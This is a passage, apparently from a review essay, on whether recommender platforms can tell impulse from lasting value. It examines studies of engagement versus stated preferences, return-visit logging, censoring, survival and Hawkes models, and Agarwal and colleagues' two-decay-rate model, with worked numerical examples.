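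The choice of articles probably made the trade-off look gentler than it would be on a real platform. Khambatta and colleagues selected the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal preferences for them differed so much. In their training sample, the ideal pick scored about 15 points higher than the actual pick on a 100-point scale of how much people ideally wanted to read it, and only about 4 points lower on how much they actually wanted to. With these articles, a recommender could serve people's ideal preferences while losing little immediate appeal. A feed that chooses among millions of videos can find items far more tempting than the best of ten news stories.

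### Unwanted viewing and next-day return

Khambatta and colleagues asked people whether they would return, while Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, measured whether users actually did. They study two states that a click can hide. Hesitation is being unsure whether an item is interesting and spending effort to find out. Tolerance is continuing with an item for a while after losing interest. Neither requires a divided self, because someone can misjudge a video from its title and picture.

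Two surveys on a Chinese website for software developers produced 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. Of the respondents, 94% said they had hesitated over a recommendation. In the second survey, 59% said they felt frustrated or that their time had been wasted after exploring something at length and finding it uninteresting, and 70% said they would eventually leave a platform where this kept happening. The yes-or-no questions described the annoyance in some detail before asking about it, so the 70% is better evidence of irritation than of future departures.

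In logs from the shopping site Taobao (about 143,000 users) and the short-video app Kuaishou (about 26,500), people who showed more tolerance in one week were more likely to be less active in the next. On Taobao, though, the measure of tolerance was the number of items a person clicked without buying or saving them. Anyone who was unusually active on the site one week would score high, and would probably click less the following week regardless of how they had felt.

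The strongest part is an experiment on a Chinese video service with tens of millions of users. Its ranking model had counted every click as a sign of interest. Zou and colleagues changed this for clicks where the person watched a smaller share of the video than they usually did. In two test groups, the model treated these clicks as negative examples during training, and in two others, as positive examples with reduced weight. The experiment ran for seven days, with 80,000 users in each test group and a control group of similar size.

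The share of users who returned the next day rose in all four groups, by an average of 0.67% and 0.36% with the first method and 0.15% and 0.58% with the second. Time on the platform, a common measure of engagement, fell by 1.2% to 1.8% in three of the groups and hardly changed in the fourth.

The gain in retention is less certain than these averages suggest, because they have no confidence intervals and the daily figures range from −1.82% to +2.70%. Retention was above the control group's on 21 of the 28 days. If the days are treated as independent, the average gain is roughly 0.5%, with a standard error of about 0.2, although none of the four weeks would be convincing alone. There was probably a small real effect on next-day return, but a seven-day test can't show whether it lasted.

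The experiment did not include a survey of users' satisfaction. Zou and colleagues interpret the shorter visits and more frequent returns as a sign that people were wasting less time, but people may also have found less to watch one evening and tried again the next. The platform would have needed to survey some of the 320,000 people in the test groups to tell which explanation was right.

### Where engagement and satisfaction agree

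Focusing on the gap between engagement and satisfaction can make engagement look worse than it is. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, articles chosen based on people's actual wants beat random articles on every measure, including how much better off people felt. Predicting what someone wants to read right now is therefore a good deal better than guessing, even by their own considered judgement. The dispute is over how much a platform could gain by predicting something else. Jonathan Stray, discussing the industry workshop's findings in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement*, likewise said that ranking by engagement isn't universally bad for users.

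Some of the content that critics of engagement most dislike also does well on other measures. In *Ranking by engagement*, Tom Cunningham distinguishes low-quality content, such as clickbait, from what platforms call sensitive content, such as nudity, bad language, abuse and fiercely partisan politics. Low-quality content attracts engagement but typically hurts retention, while sensitive content often increases both. Users also often say they prefer sensitive content when platforms survey them, though the survey results are mixed. A platform that switched from clicks to return visits would probably show less clickbait but might well show more abuse. When sensitive content does well on clicks, surveys and return visits, the remaining objection is its effect on other people, which measures of the user's own satisfaction don't capture.

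Agreement also varies from person to person. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let people set sliders for the values they wanted in their feed, then compared the resulting order of posts with the engagement-based order. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average agreement was 0.06, so the two orders were almost unrelated. But individual feeds ranged from −0.57, where the orders largely conflicted, to 0.67, where they largely matched. Ranking by engagement already gives people at the upper end much of what they say they want. An average over all users doesn't show who these people are or whom engagement ranking serves worst.

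### Three explanations for a gap

When people engage with something and then say they didn't want it, there are at least three possible reasons: they acted on impulse, they engaged because they disagreed, or their answers are unreliable. If the cause is impulse, the platform should look for content that people find hard to stop consuming and show less of it. If it is disagreement, the platform should count replies differently. If the answers are unreliable, the platform may do best to keep relying on behaviour.

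People's stated preferences could be unreliable because people want to look serious, to a researcher or to themselves. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults put together an ideal news feed for a hypothetical person. They favoured accuracy and diversity, and judged the resulting feeds better and more satisfying than ordinary ones. Choosing for someone else removes some of the pressure to look serious, but it also encourages people to say what a feed ought to contain, which may not be what they would want to scroll through themselves.

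The larger studies contain some evidence that participants answered candidly. In the X study, stated values predicted what people liked and reposted, although reposting is public and a wish to look good could explain both the stated values and the reposts. Milli and colleagues' participants kept many attacks on their political opponents in their preferred feeds, which they would be unlikely to do if they were trying to impress a researcher. Khambatta and colleagues' participants admitted to enjoying the less edifying articles more. However, people might say they felt "better off" after reading about personal finance in order to seem sensible, and the experiment can't rule that out.

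An older study of DVD rentals, *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009), avoids the problem by using rental records instead of asking customers questions. The records cover 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals over four months in 2006 at Quickflix, an Australian company. Customers kept an ordered list of films they wanted, had up to three at home at a time and paid no late fees. They chose each film days or weeks ahead when they added it to the list, and chose again when they decided which disc to watch that evening. The study used each disc's return date as a sign of when the customer had watched it.

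A separate group of 145 Americans rated how far each film was a "should" film, with mainly long-term benefits, or a "want" film, with mainly immediate ones. Documentaries tend to be "should" films, and action films tend to be "want" films. A given customer kept "should" films longer than "want" films. Customers returned 12% of pairs of successive rentals in the reverse of the order they had rented them. A reversal was 1.3% more likely when the first film rented was more of a "should" film than the second. This effect is small, but it is in the direction expected from present bias.

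This study comes closest to telling the three explanations apart. Unreliable survey answers can't account for the result, because the study used the order in which customers actually rented and returned films. Disagreement is also an unlikely explanation, since people don't normally rent a documentary to argue with it. That leaves impulse, or some sensible reason for delay, such as waiting for a free evening to watch a demanding film. Milkman and colleagues argue against a sensible reason by showing that the extra time customers held "should" films shrank as they gained experience with the service. If the delay had been the best plan all along, customers would have had no reason to shorten it.

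None of the social media studies can separate all three explanations this way. The X study is best placed to detect disagreement because it treats replies separately, but it depends on stated values throughout. The DVD study avoids stated answers but doesn't measure satisfaction, so its records show that customers put off the worthier film but not whether they regretted watching the other one first.

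## How return visits are recorded and modelled

In their experiment, Zou and colleagues checked only whether users came back the next day. A platform's log records the time of every action, so it also shows whether a user came back after an hour, a week or two months. Anyone who wants to learn from those gaps first has to decide what counts as a visit and how to treat users who haven't returned yet.

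### From timestamps to return times

Suppose the video app logs Hanna's actions at 9:30, 9:34, 9:52, 10:40 and 10:43 p.m., and then at 7:15 the next morning. The log doesn't mark where one visit ends and the next begins. The usual solution is to start a new visit, or session, at the first action after the user has been inactive for longer than some cut-off. Where sessions begin and end depends a good deal on the cut-off chosen.

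| Cut-off | Sessions | Return times | Average return time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 | 18 min, 48 min, 8 h 32 min | 3 h 13 min |
| 30 minutes | 3 | 48 min, 8 h 32 min | 4 h 40 min |
| 60 minutes | 2 | 8 h 32 min | 8 h 32 min |

If Hanna put her phone down at 9:52 to eat supper and always meant to pick it up again, a 30-minute cut-off counts her break as a departure and a return. This matters because the proposal to treat return as evidence depends on her having stepped away and then made a new decision to come back.

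Kapoor, Sun and colleagues (2014), in *A hazard based approach to user return time prediction*, avoided the problem by working in whole days. They counted a visit on any day when the user did at least one thing on the service (Kapoor, 2014, *Models of Dynamic User Preferences and their Applications to Recommendation and Retention*). This removes short interruptions, but it also counts two hours of use in an evening the same as a glance at the app.

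Researchers also differ on when the gap between visits starts. *A Recurrent Neural Network Survival Model* (Grob, Cardoso and colleagues, 2018) describes return time as running from the end of one session to the start of the next, but its formula subtracts one start time from another. The difference hardly matters for online shoppers who stay away for weeks, but it matters more for someone who spends two hours in an app and returns the next morning.

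### Users who have not come back yet

Suppose a platform follows ten users for ten days after a session. Six come back after an average of two days, and four are still away at the end. Averaging over only the six gives a return time of two days, which is too short because it leaves out everyone who is slow to return. Counting the other four as returning after ten days raises the average to 5.2 days, which is still too short because those four will take longer than ten days.

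The data show only that the four users' return times are longer than ten days, so it would also be wrong to call these users lost. Statisticians call such observations right-censored, and they can be a large part of the data. Grob and colleagues studied customers of ASOS, an online fashion retailer, and found that 36% did not return during the prediction period.

Many analysts count a user as gone after a fixed period of inactivity. *Effects of Algorithmic Visibility on Conspiracy Communities* (2025), a study of a Reddit forum, counts newcomers as departed if they posted nothing in the last 30 days of 2019. Someone who last posted on 25 November and came back on 5 January would therefore count as departed.

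Kapoor and colleagues set a limit of 60 days on return times and treated anything longer as censored. They also tried lower limits. On the larger of their two datasets, the typical prediction error was 16.6 days with a limit of 60 days and 5.0 days with a limit of 15. The error fell because a lower limit leaves less room to be wrong, not because the model got better at predicting people, so accuracy figures from studies with different limits aren't comparable.

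### Arrival intensity and the likelihood of a log

Censored observations are still useful, because a model can give a probability to the event "not back yet". The survival probability S(t) is the chance that a user is still away a time t after the last visit. (The term comes from medicine, and here a user "survives" by staying away. In the Reddit study, where the event of interest is leaving, a user survives by remaining active.)

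The arrival intensity λ(t), or hazard, is the rate at which the user is expected to arrive at a given moment, given the past visits and the fact that the user hasn't come back since the last one. In a very short interval dt, the chance of an arrival is λ(t)dt and the chance of no arrival is 1 − λ(t)dt. Multiplying the chances of no arrival over all the short intervals up to t gives

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du)

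At a constant rate of 0.3 visits a day, 55% of users would still be away after two days and 12% after a week.

A visit history consists of the moments when the user arrived and the stretches in between when she didn't. For three visits at times t₁, t₂ and t₃ in a record that runs from 0 to the end of the observation period, E, the likelihood is

L = λ(t₁) · λ(t₂) · λ(t₃) · exp(−∫₀ᴱ λ(u) du)

The three intensities account for the arrivals, and the exponential accounts for there being no others. To fit a model, the analyst looks for the parameters that maximize L.

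The simplest model is the Poisson process, in which the intensity is a constant, μ, regardless of earlier visits. Suppose Hanna visits on days 1, 4 and 8 of a ten-day record. The likelihood is then L = μ³ · e^(−10μ), which is about 0.00037 when μ is 0.1 visits a day, 0.00134 when μ is 0.3 and 0.00005 when μ is 1. L is largest when μ is exactly 0.3, which is three visits divided by ten days.

The calculation should include the final two days, which had no visits, because they are a censored gap. Stopping the record at the last visit would give 3/8 = 0.375, which is too high.

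The same method gives a better answer for the ten users. The six who returned each contribute an intensity and a survival probability to the likelihood, while the four who didn't contribute only a survival probability. The ten users waited 52 days in total and returned six times, so the estimated rate is 6/52 a day and the estimated average return time is 8.7 days. This is more than four times the naive figure of two days, but it assumes that the rate is constant.

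### How one visit can raise the chance of another

With a constant rate, the likelihood doesn't depend on when Hanna's visits occur. Three visits spread over ten days and three within 24 hours both give 0.00134. But real activity tends to come in bursts, and return is used as evidence in the hope that a good visit makes later ones more likely.

A Hawkes process allows for this by letting each visit raise the intensity for a while. With an effect that fades exponentially, the intensity is

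λ(t) = μ + Σ αβ · e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

where the sum runs over all visits before t. The base rate μ is the rate of visits that don't depend on earlier ones. The infectivity α is the expected number of later visits that one visit directly sets off, and the decay rate β is how fast the effect fades. Immediately after a visit, the intensity jumps by αβ. The total area under the fading curve is α, however fast it fades.

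Triggered visits can trigger more visits, so each visit from the base rate leads on average to 1 + α + α² + … = 1/(1 − α) visits, including itself. If α were 1 or more, visits would multiply without limit. With μ = 0.15 a day and α = 0.5, the long-run average is 0.3 visits a day, the same as in the Poisson example.

If β is 1 per day, half the effect of a visit is gone after about 17 hours. For Hanna's visits on days 1, 4 and 8, the Hawkes likelihood is then about 0.0002, and the constant-rate likelihood is six times as high. If she had visited 2, 2.5 and 3 days into the record, the Hawkes likelihood would be about 0.0022, compared with 0.0013 for the constant rate. Three visits are far too few to choose between models, but such differences accumulate over a long history.

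The model needs separate parameters for infectivity and decay rate to distinguish a brief effect from a lasting one. Suppose two kinds of visit each trigger half a further visit on average, but the effect of the first decays at a rate of 1 per day and that of the second at 0.05 per day. The first initially raises the intensity by 0.5 visits per day, and most of that increase is gone within two or three days. The second raises it by only 0.025, but half of that increase remains after two weeks. Agarwal and colleagues use this difference to separate impulse from utility by giving each visit both a fast and a slow effect.

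Not every model of this family separates how long the effect of a past choice lasts from how large it is. *Recurrent Poisson Factorization for Temporal Recommendation* (Hosseini, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2017) presents a model that predicts when a user will play a given song or choose a given product. The base rate depends on how well the item matches the user's tastes. In the simplest version, each past choice of the item adds e^(−ωt) to the rate, where t is the time since that choice. A smaller ω makes the effect last longer and also makes it larger, since each choice leads directly to 1/ω others on average.

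The phrase "sets off" can suggest more than the model shows. When visits cluster in time, the model attributes the later ones to the earlier ones, but a free week at home could produce the same cluster. So could a short session cut-off, which would divide Hanna's single evening into three visits and make her appear to have strong, brief urges to return.

### Models that predict when users return

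Kapoor and colleagues wanted to help free music services find users who were drifting away. They used the Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool of medical statistics:

λ(t) = λ₀(t) · exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The baseline λ₀(t) describes how the chance of return changes as an absence gets longer. The x's are facts about the user, and each coefficient b determines how strongly one of those facts scales the intensity up or down. The researchers used this model to calculate the expected number of days until the user's next visit.

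The model was tested on the listening histories of about a thousand users of the music site Last.fm and on 73,465 users of a larger service. When it predicted Last.fm visits in the first three months of 2009, its typical error was 8.5 days. Always guessing the average gave an error of 10.4 days, and the best competing method, a decision tree, gave 9.2 days.

A user's past habits were the most useful predictor. Each extra day a user typically visited in an active week raised their intensity by about 27%. Each song played during the last visit raised it by 0.13%, so a hundred more songs raised it by 14%. The share of songs the user skipped had no statistically significant effect. Kapoor lists songs played and songs skipped as measures of "satisfaction and engagement", but the number of songs is as ambiguous as the length of a session. The model predicts only when the user will return, which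 doesn't require resolving that ambiguity.

The Last.fm baseline fell steeply with time away, which Kapoor calls "inertia": the longer people stay away, the less likely they are to return soon. A simpler explanation could also be that users who return quickly leave the group still away, so that slower users make up more of it. Suppose half of a service's users return at a constant 0.5 a day and the other half at a constant 0.05. The average intensity is 0.275 at first. After ten days nearly everyone still away belongs to the slower half, and the average has dropped to about 0.055, although nobody's own rate has changed. The Cox model allows only for differences between users that its measured variables capture.

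Jing and Smola (2017), in *Neural Survival Recommender*, combined the survival approach with a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary of earlier steps. Their model predicted both the time until a user's next session and what the user would choose in it. According to Vassøy and de Souza da Silva (2019), in *Time is of the Essence*, it predicted timing more accurately than several point-process models, including a Hawkes process. Like the model of Kapoor and colleagues, it did not separate utility from impulse, so correctly predicting that Hanna will open the app on Thursday counts as a success even if she opens it out of habit.

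Scoring return-time predictions only on customers who came back can favour the wrong model. On the ASOS data, Grob and colleagues compared a neural network trained only on returning customers with one that also learned from censored cases, the customers who had not returned by the end of the observation period. Among customers who came back, the first network had a typical error of 29 days and the second 60. But the first identified none of the customers who didn't return, while the second identified 54% of them, or 61% once the researchers accounted for how long each customer had already been away. On a broader measure of telling the two groups apart, the second network scored only slightly higher than a Cox model (0.796 against 0.793).

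### How predictable individual returns are

More recent work suggests that return times are hard to predict from the data companies usually collect. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying What Helps Customer-Return Timing*, studied Thumbtack, an American marketplace for home services, and three public datasets of online shopping activity. The best single predictor of a gap was always the previous gap, but it explained only 1.4% to 6.3% of the variation. Season and region explained almost nothing on Thumbtack.

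However, letting the intensity change with the time since the last event made a large difference, improving the fit on all four datasets. Once the model included this, adding the type of product, the customer's estimated value or the season brought no clear improvement. To check that their method could find a useful signal, Lee and colleagues planted an artificial one in the data and recovered it.

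They describe returns as "near-memoryless", which is true in the sense that the length of one gap does little to predict the next. The term can't mean that the intensity stays constant during a gap, because letting it change improved the model. The low predictability is a bigger problem for anyone trying to infer the value of a session. If Hanna is like the shoppers, her next return time will depend mostly on things the platform doesn't record, and the effect of one good evening will show only in an average over many such evenings.

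Censoring makes forecasts hard to check, because researchers can't score a prediction until the event has happened. *Training-Set Conditionally Valid Prediction Sets with Right-Censored Data* (2025) uses three weeks of logins by 2,476 app users to predict when each will reach a given number of active days. To be able to check the predictions, the researchers chose the ninth active day, which every user had reached, and hid everything after the eleventh or twelfth day from the model.

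Other new studies look at groups of users. *PPDL* (2026) uses the first 30 days of data to forecast a short-video platform's retention over 335 days. Its forecasts are for whole channels of users and are meant to guide advertising spending, so they don't need to explain why any one person returns. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) compares users of Asta, an AI research assistant, by what they did on their first visit. Those who did nothing took longest to return. Among people who had submitted at least one query, clicking a link predicted return at least as well as giving a thumbs up. The comparison can't show that the click or the useful result behind it brought anyone back, since people with a serious research task would be more likely both to click and to return.

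### When use depletes interest

In a Hawkes process, a visit can only raise the rate of later visits, so the model can't account for the most common reason for staying away, having had enough for now. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023) make this criticism in *Learning to Suggest Breaks* and propose a model in which use can either raise or lower the rate of later visits.

They define the visit rate λ as one divided by the gap between interactions, so a gap of half a day is a rate of two a day. They also give the user a level of interest, z, between 0 and 1. After each interaction, both change:

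λᵢ = λᵢ₋₁ · (1 − α + βᵢzᵢ)

zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ · (1 + γ(1 − zᵢ₋₁) − δλᵢ₋₁)

Here α and β have new meanings. The visit rate falls by a fraction α unless something supports it, and βᵢ is the support from the recommended item's utility. γ sets how fast interest recovers, and δ sets how fast frequent use depletes it.

If α = 0.1 and β = 0.4, each interaction raises the visit rate by 30% when the user's interest z is full (z = 1). Frequent visits drain her interest faster, and once z falls to 0.25, the rate stops rising. At z = 0.1, each interaction lowers the rate by 6%, even though the videos are worth as much to her as before. Heavy use this week can therefore lead to fewer visits next week, so a platform would be wrong to treat every longer gap as a sign of poor content.

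Saig and Rosenfeld use the model to decide how often a platform should suggest a break. If it does so in a share p of interactions, the visit rate settles at

λ* = (γ/δ) · (1/(1 − p)) · (1 − (α/β)/(1 − p))

or at zero if this is negative. With the same α and β, and with γ equal to δ, the rate is 0.75 a day without breaks. The best value of p is 0.5, which raises the rate to 1 a day. But the count includes the occasions when the user arrives and sees only a suggestion to take a break. Interactions that actually show her something fall from 0.75 to 0.5 a day, so a platform could report more frequent visits while people watched less.

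In a simulation by Saig and Rosenfeld based on a million film ratings, breaks tailored to each user raised the number of interactions by 6%. A simple rule that suggested a break whenever use passed a fixed threshold raised it by 5.7%, though the researchers picked the best threshold with hindsight. The ratings were real, but the visits were simulated with equations that assume people return sooner after content they value. Saig and Rosenfeld acknowledge that further work is needed to establish how well the model describes real users.

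## A model that separates impulse from utility by how long their effects last

In their simulation, Saig and Rosenfeld assume that people come back sooner after content they value. But people may also come back soon after content that merely hooked them, so we can't tell from a short gap alone which kind of visit came before it. Agarwal and colleagues try to separate the two cases by modeling each visit as having a short-lived effect through System 1 and a lasting one through System 2.

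### Two hidden vectors for each user

A platform can describe each video by a vector, a list of numbers that measure how much of each feature the video has. Suppose the app uses only two features, suspense and practical instruction, and a negative number means less than usual. Hanna's moreishness vector, u₁ = (0.8, −0.4), describes what her System 1 finds hard to stop watching, and her utility vector, u₂ = (−0.4, 0.8), describes what her System 2 values. The platform knows the videos' vectors but has to estimate Hanna's.

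We score how well a video matches one of her vectors by multiplying the two vectors feature by feature and adding the results. A cliffhanger with the vector (0.5, −0.5) scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 for moreishness and −0.6 for utility. Agarwal and colleagues limit the length of the vectors so that these scores lie between −1 and 1.

A session's vector is the average of the vectors of its items. In the simulations, each of its two scores becomes an infectivity by the rule

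α = (score + 1)/4

An evening of cliffhangers like the one above therefore has an infectivity of 0.4 through System 1 and 0.1 through System 2. Neither can exceed 0.5, which keeps visits from multiplying without limit.

The model averages over items, so it ignores how long a session lasted. In the model, Hanna's 46 videos have the same effect on her later visits as a single video with the same average vector, even though the extra items cause the damage in Kleinberg and colleagues' account. Agarwal and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items the user engaged with, or summarising the session with a neural network, but they don't try either.

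The rule also means that no session can make a user less likely to return. An evening unrelated to what Hanna values has a utility of 0 but still gets an infectivity of 0.25. The worst possible evening gets an infectivity of 0, which leaves her return rate unchanged, so regret can appear only as a smaller increase in that rate.

### The arrival intensity

The rate at which the user is expected to arrive at time t is

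λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁ᵢβ₁ · e^(−β₁(t − tᵢ)) + α₂ᵢβ₂ · e^(−β₂(t − tᵢ))]

where the sum runs over all the user's visits before t. This is the Hawkes process from before, with two fading effects per visit in place of one:

- μ is the base rate of visits that earlier visits didn't set off.
- tᵢ is the time of the i-th visit.
- α₁ᵢ is the number of later visits that visit i is expected to set off directly through System 1. It depends on how well the session matched u₁.
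- α₂ᵢ is the corresponding number for System 2 and depends on u₂.
- β₁ and β₂ are the decay rates of the two effects. They belong to the user and don't change from one session to the next.

Agarwal and colleagues assume that β₁ is larger than β₂, so the System 1 effect fades faster. They reason that people may get bored with a platform when only engagement draws them to it, whereas something useful keeps giving them a reason to return. The argument depends largely on this assumption. Visit times can at best show that one effect fades quickly and another slowly, and a platform needs the assumption to identify the slower one as utility.

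### A moreish session and a useful one

In this example, the fast effect decays at a rate of 4 per unit of time and the slow effect at a rate of 1. Hanna's evening of cliffhangers has infectivities of 0.4 (fast) and 0.1 (slow), while an evening of useful videos has 0.1 (fast) and 0.4 (slow). The table shows how much each session adds to her arrival intensity over time, and how many of the visits it directly triggers are still to come.

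| Time since the session | Added intensity, moreish | Added intensity, useful | Visits to come, moreish | Visits to come, useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.066 | 0.154 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.054 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Immediately after the session, the moreish evening adds more than twice as much to the intensity as the useful one. The two contributions are equal at about 0.46 time units, and after two units the useful evening adds nearly four times as much.

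A moreish session and a useful one each directly trigger half a visit on average, so we can't distinguish them by the number of returns or by the long-run visit rate. With a base rate of 0.3, a user who saw only moreish sessions would settle at 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6 visits per unit of time, and so would a user who saw only useful ones. Someone can keep returning indefinitely to a platform that serves only moreish content, because each visit renews the short-lived pull before it fully fades. The two users would differ only in the timing of their visits, which would be more tightly bunched for the first user.

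A short follow-up can even make the less useful session look better. If time is measured in days and earlier visits no longer have any effect, Hanna has a 53% chance of returning within 24 hours of the moreish evening and a 48% chance after the useful one. A platform that judged content by whether people came back within a day would choose the cliffhangers.

### Estimating the vectors from visit times

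To fit the model, Agarwal and colleagues look for the numbers that make the recorded visit times most probable, which is the maximum-likelihood method described earlier. If the record ends at time E, the logarithm of the likelihood is

log L = Σ log λ(tᵢ) − μE − Σ [α₁ᵢ(1 − e^(−β₁(E − tᵢ))) + α₂ᵢ(1 − e^(−β₂(E − tᵢ)))]

The first sum accounts for the visits that took place, and the remaining terms add up to the model's expected number of visits over the whole record.

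The content of the sessions affects the likelihood through the α's. If Hanna tends to return within hours of watching suspense and days after watching instruction, the likelihood is highest when suspense has a large weight in u₁ and instruction has a large weight in u₂. The calculation uses no likes, watch time or other engagement from her sessions. With ten features, the platform has to estimate 23 numbers for each user, ten for each vector plus μ, β₁ and β₂. It starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts all 23 to raise the likelihood.

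A single return is weak evidence of which of the two evenings Hanna had. If earlier visits have no effect, a return 0.1 time units later is about 1.5 times as likely after the moreish evening as after the useful one, while a return 1.5 units later is about 1.3 times as likely after the useful evening. To learn her tastes, the platform has to combine evidence from many returns after sessions with different content.

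Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, unlimited data would determine all the model's parameters uniquely. In their simulations, the estimates also got closer to the true values as the amount of data grew. But each sample contained 1,000 sessions, which would take a user roughly 1,500 units of time to produce at the simulated visit rates. Agarwal and colleagues don't specify how long a unit is, and both natural choices cause problems. If it is a day, one sample takes about four years, and the "slow" effect loses half its strength in 17 hours. If it is a week, the slow effect takes a more plausible five days or so to lose half its strength, but one sample takes nearly thirty years.

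Real histories are usually much shorter. In *Time is of the Essence*, Vassøy and colleagues fitted an ordinary Hawkes process to each user's last fifteen sessions as a baseline for predicting return times, though they also tried the full training record. Fifteen sessions contain fourteen gaps, fewer than the 23 numbers to be estimated here. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a platform could combine users who behave alike into one "super user", estimate shared vectors and then refine them for each person. That would help with the shortage of data, but users with similar logs may be similar mainly in their impulses.

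### Ranking by the utility vector

Once the platform has estimated u₂, it scores each item by how well the item's vector matches u₂ and ranks the items from highest score to lowest. It can also add variety by choosing items at random, with higher-scoring items more likely to be chosen. The platform doesn't use u₁ for ranking. It needed u₁ only to account for the quick returns, which would otherwise distort its estimate of u₂.

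The ranking therefore doesn't penalise moreishness. Two videos with equal utility scores rank equally even if one is far harder to stop watching. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model that difference harms the user, who loses W on every unwanted item. A platform using this ranking would have to hope that the harm makes people less inclined to return in the long run and so shows up in u₂ as lower utility.

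Ranking this way maximizes the user's utility per session, but not necessarily over time. Agarwal and colleagues point out that an item with good utility and good moreishness can provide more utility over a long period than the item with the best utility, because it brings the user back more often. They also mention alternating between useful and moreish sessions.

Suppose content X has a fast infectivity of 0.1 and a slow infectivity of 0.5, while content Y has 0.4 and 0.45. With a base rate of 0.3, a user who always gets X visits 0.75 times per unit of time and gains 0.5 in utility per visit, or 0.375 per unit of time. A user who always gets Y visits twice per unit of time and gains 0.45 per visit, or 0.9 per unit of time.

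The comparison favours Y because utility in this model can't fall below zero, so an extra visit never makes a user worse off. If Hanna gave up 0.46 in utility from other activities each time she visited, X would leave her slightly better off and Y slightly worse off. Ranking by utility per session is the safer of the two goals for a platform that can't see what its users give up.

### The simulated comparison with engagement

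Agarwal and colleagues tested the ranking on artificial users, one at a time. They created 1,000 items in ten dimensions, set the base rate to 0.3 and the decay rates to 4 and 1, and generated visits from the model's own equation. Each session contained one to six items picked at random. After fitting the model, they selected the ten items that best matched the estimated u₂ and calculated how much utility these would give the user, which can be at most 0.5.

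They compared this with a ranking by engagement. Their model doesn't describe how engagement arises, so they assumed that it follows the sum of the two vectors, u₁ + u₂, and ranked items by how closely each matched that sum. They say they took the idea from Kleinberg and colleagues, in whose model both systems lengthen a session.

One experiment varied how far the two vectors conflict. The utility vector points along a direction A, and the moreishness vector is −s·A + B, rescaled to length 1, where B is perpendicular to A. When s is negative, the two vectors partly agree, as when useful videos are also entertaining. When s is positive, they partly conflict, for example because overuse keeps the user from other activities. The utility ranking achieved the full 0.5. The engagement ranking's utility dropped sharply once s became positive, and even a small conflict cut it almost in half.

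The drop is this sudden in large part because the catalogue is artificial. Each item lies close to one of ten perpendicular directions, so about 100 items are near A, another 100 near B, and very few in between. Ignoring the small random variation among items, the engagement scores are as follows.

| s | Engagement score of an item along A | Engagement score of an item along B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
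| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

An item along A gives a utility of 0.5 and an item along B gives 0.25. As s passes zero, the top ten switches from A items to B items, and utility halves. If the catalogue had contained items in every direction, the engagement ranking at s = 0.2 would have picked items between A and B, with a utility of about 0.41, which is less than a fifth below 0.5.

The result depends just as much on how engagement combines the two vectors. Suppose engagement responded one and a half times as strongly to utility as to moreishness. At s = 0.2, items along A would then score 1.30 and items along B still 0.98, so the engagement ranking would choose the same kind of item as the utility ranking, with no loss of utility. If engagement responded more strongly to moreishness, its ranking would choose the wrong items even when the vectors were partly aligned. Nobody has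 measured how strongly engagement responds to each, and a platform that could do so would already have solved much of the problem.

A utility of 0.25 is also very poor, since items picked at random from this catalogue would average about 0.27. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment with news articles, by contrast, articles chosen based on people's immediate wants left readers feeling better off than random articles did. The simulation probably exaggerates how badly engagement ranking performs on real services, at least where the content resembles news.

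In another experiment, Agarwal and colleagues kept a mild conflict of s = 0.2. Each item now resembled either u₂ or u₁, and they varied the amount of useful content by changing the proportion. The utility ranking again achieved 0.5. The engagement ranking did very badly when few items resembled u₂ and improved steadily as their share rose.

An item that matches u₁ perfectly has the same engagement score as one that matches u₂ perfectly, so the engagement ranking picks each kind roughly in proportion to how common it is in the catalogue. Based on the geometry and ignoring random variation, the engagement ranking's utility is about 0.23 when a tenth of the catalogue is useful, 0.35 when half is, and 0.47 when nine-tenths is. The utility ranking needs only ten useful items among the thousand, provided the platform has estimated u₂ well enough to find them. A platform with a lot of poor content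 therefore has the most to gain from the method, if the method works.

The model itself generated every visit in these experiments, so they show only that the fitting procedure can recover a fast and a slow effect that the researchers built into the data. They don't show whether real visits have this structure, or whether the slow effect reflects what people value. Choosing items at random also made estimation easier than it would be on a working platform, where an engagement ranking selects most of the items in the log. If Hanna's feed has hardly ever shown her practical instruction, her visit times contain little information about whether she values it.

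### From simulated visits to real ones

Agarwal and colleagues say that they haven't tested the model in a real setting, and that people might keep returning to a platform that doesn't serve their long-term goals. They cite research that found a positive correlation between utility and long-term retention, including a paper by Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt about Netflix's recommender. They therefore expect the method to be a better guide than engagement on average, even if the model is only roughly right. That hope is reasonable, but a correlation across many users is weak evidence for how to rank videos for any one of them.

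The model requires the platform to know every item's vector in advance. Agarwal and colleagues argue that platforms have plenty of data for this, such as an item's attributes, its sound and images, and the engagement it attracts. But the vectors have to capture what makes one item worth coming back for and another merely hard to stop watching. Two cookery videos might share a topic, length and style, while only one contains a recipe that works. If their vectors are nearly identical, the platform will give them nearly identical utility scores, however long it follows the people who watched them. The platform could instead learn the items' vectors from return visits along with the users' vectors, but that makes estimation harder.

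The model also treats a user's behaviour as stationary, meaning its underlying pattern stays the same over the whole record. But visits depend on the hour and the season, and both platforms' recommendations and people's interests change. Agarwal and colleagues suggest letting the base rate μ vary with time, which would account for Hanna's free evenings and holidays. It wouldn't help if what she values changed during the years of data that the estimates seem to need.

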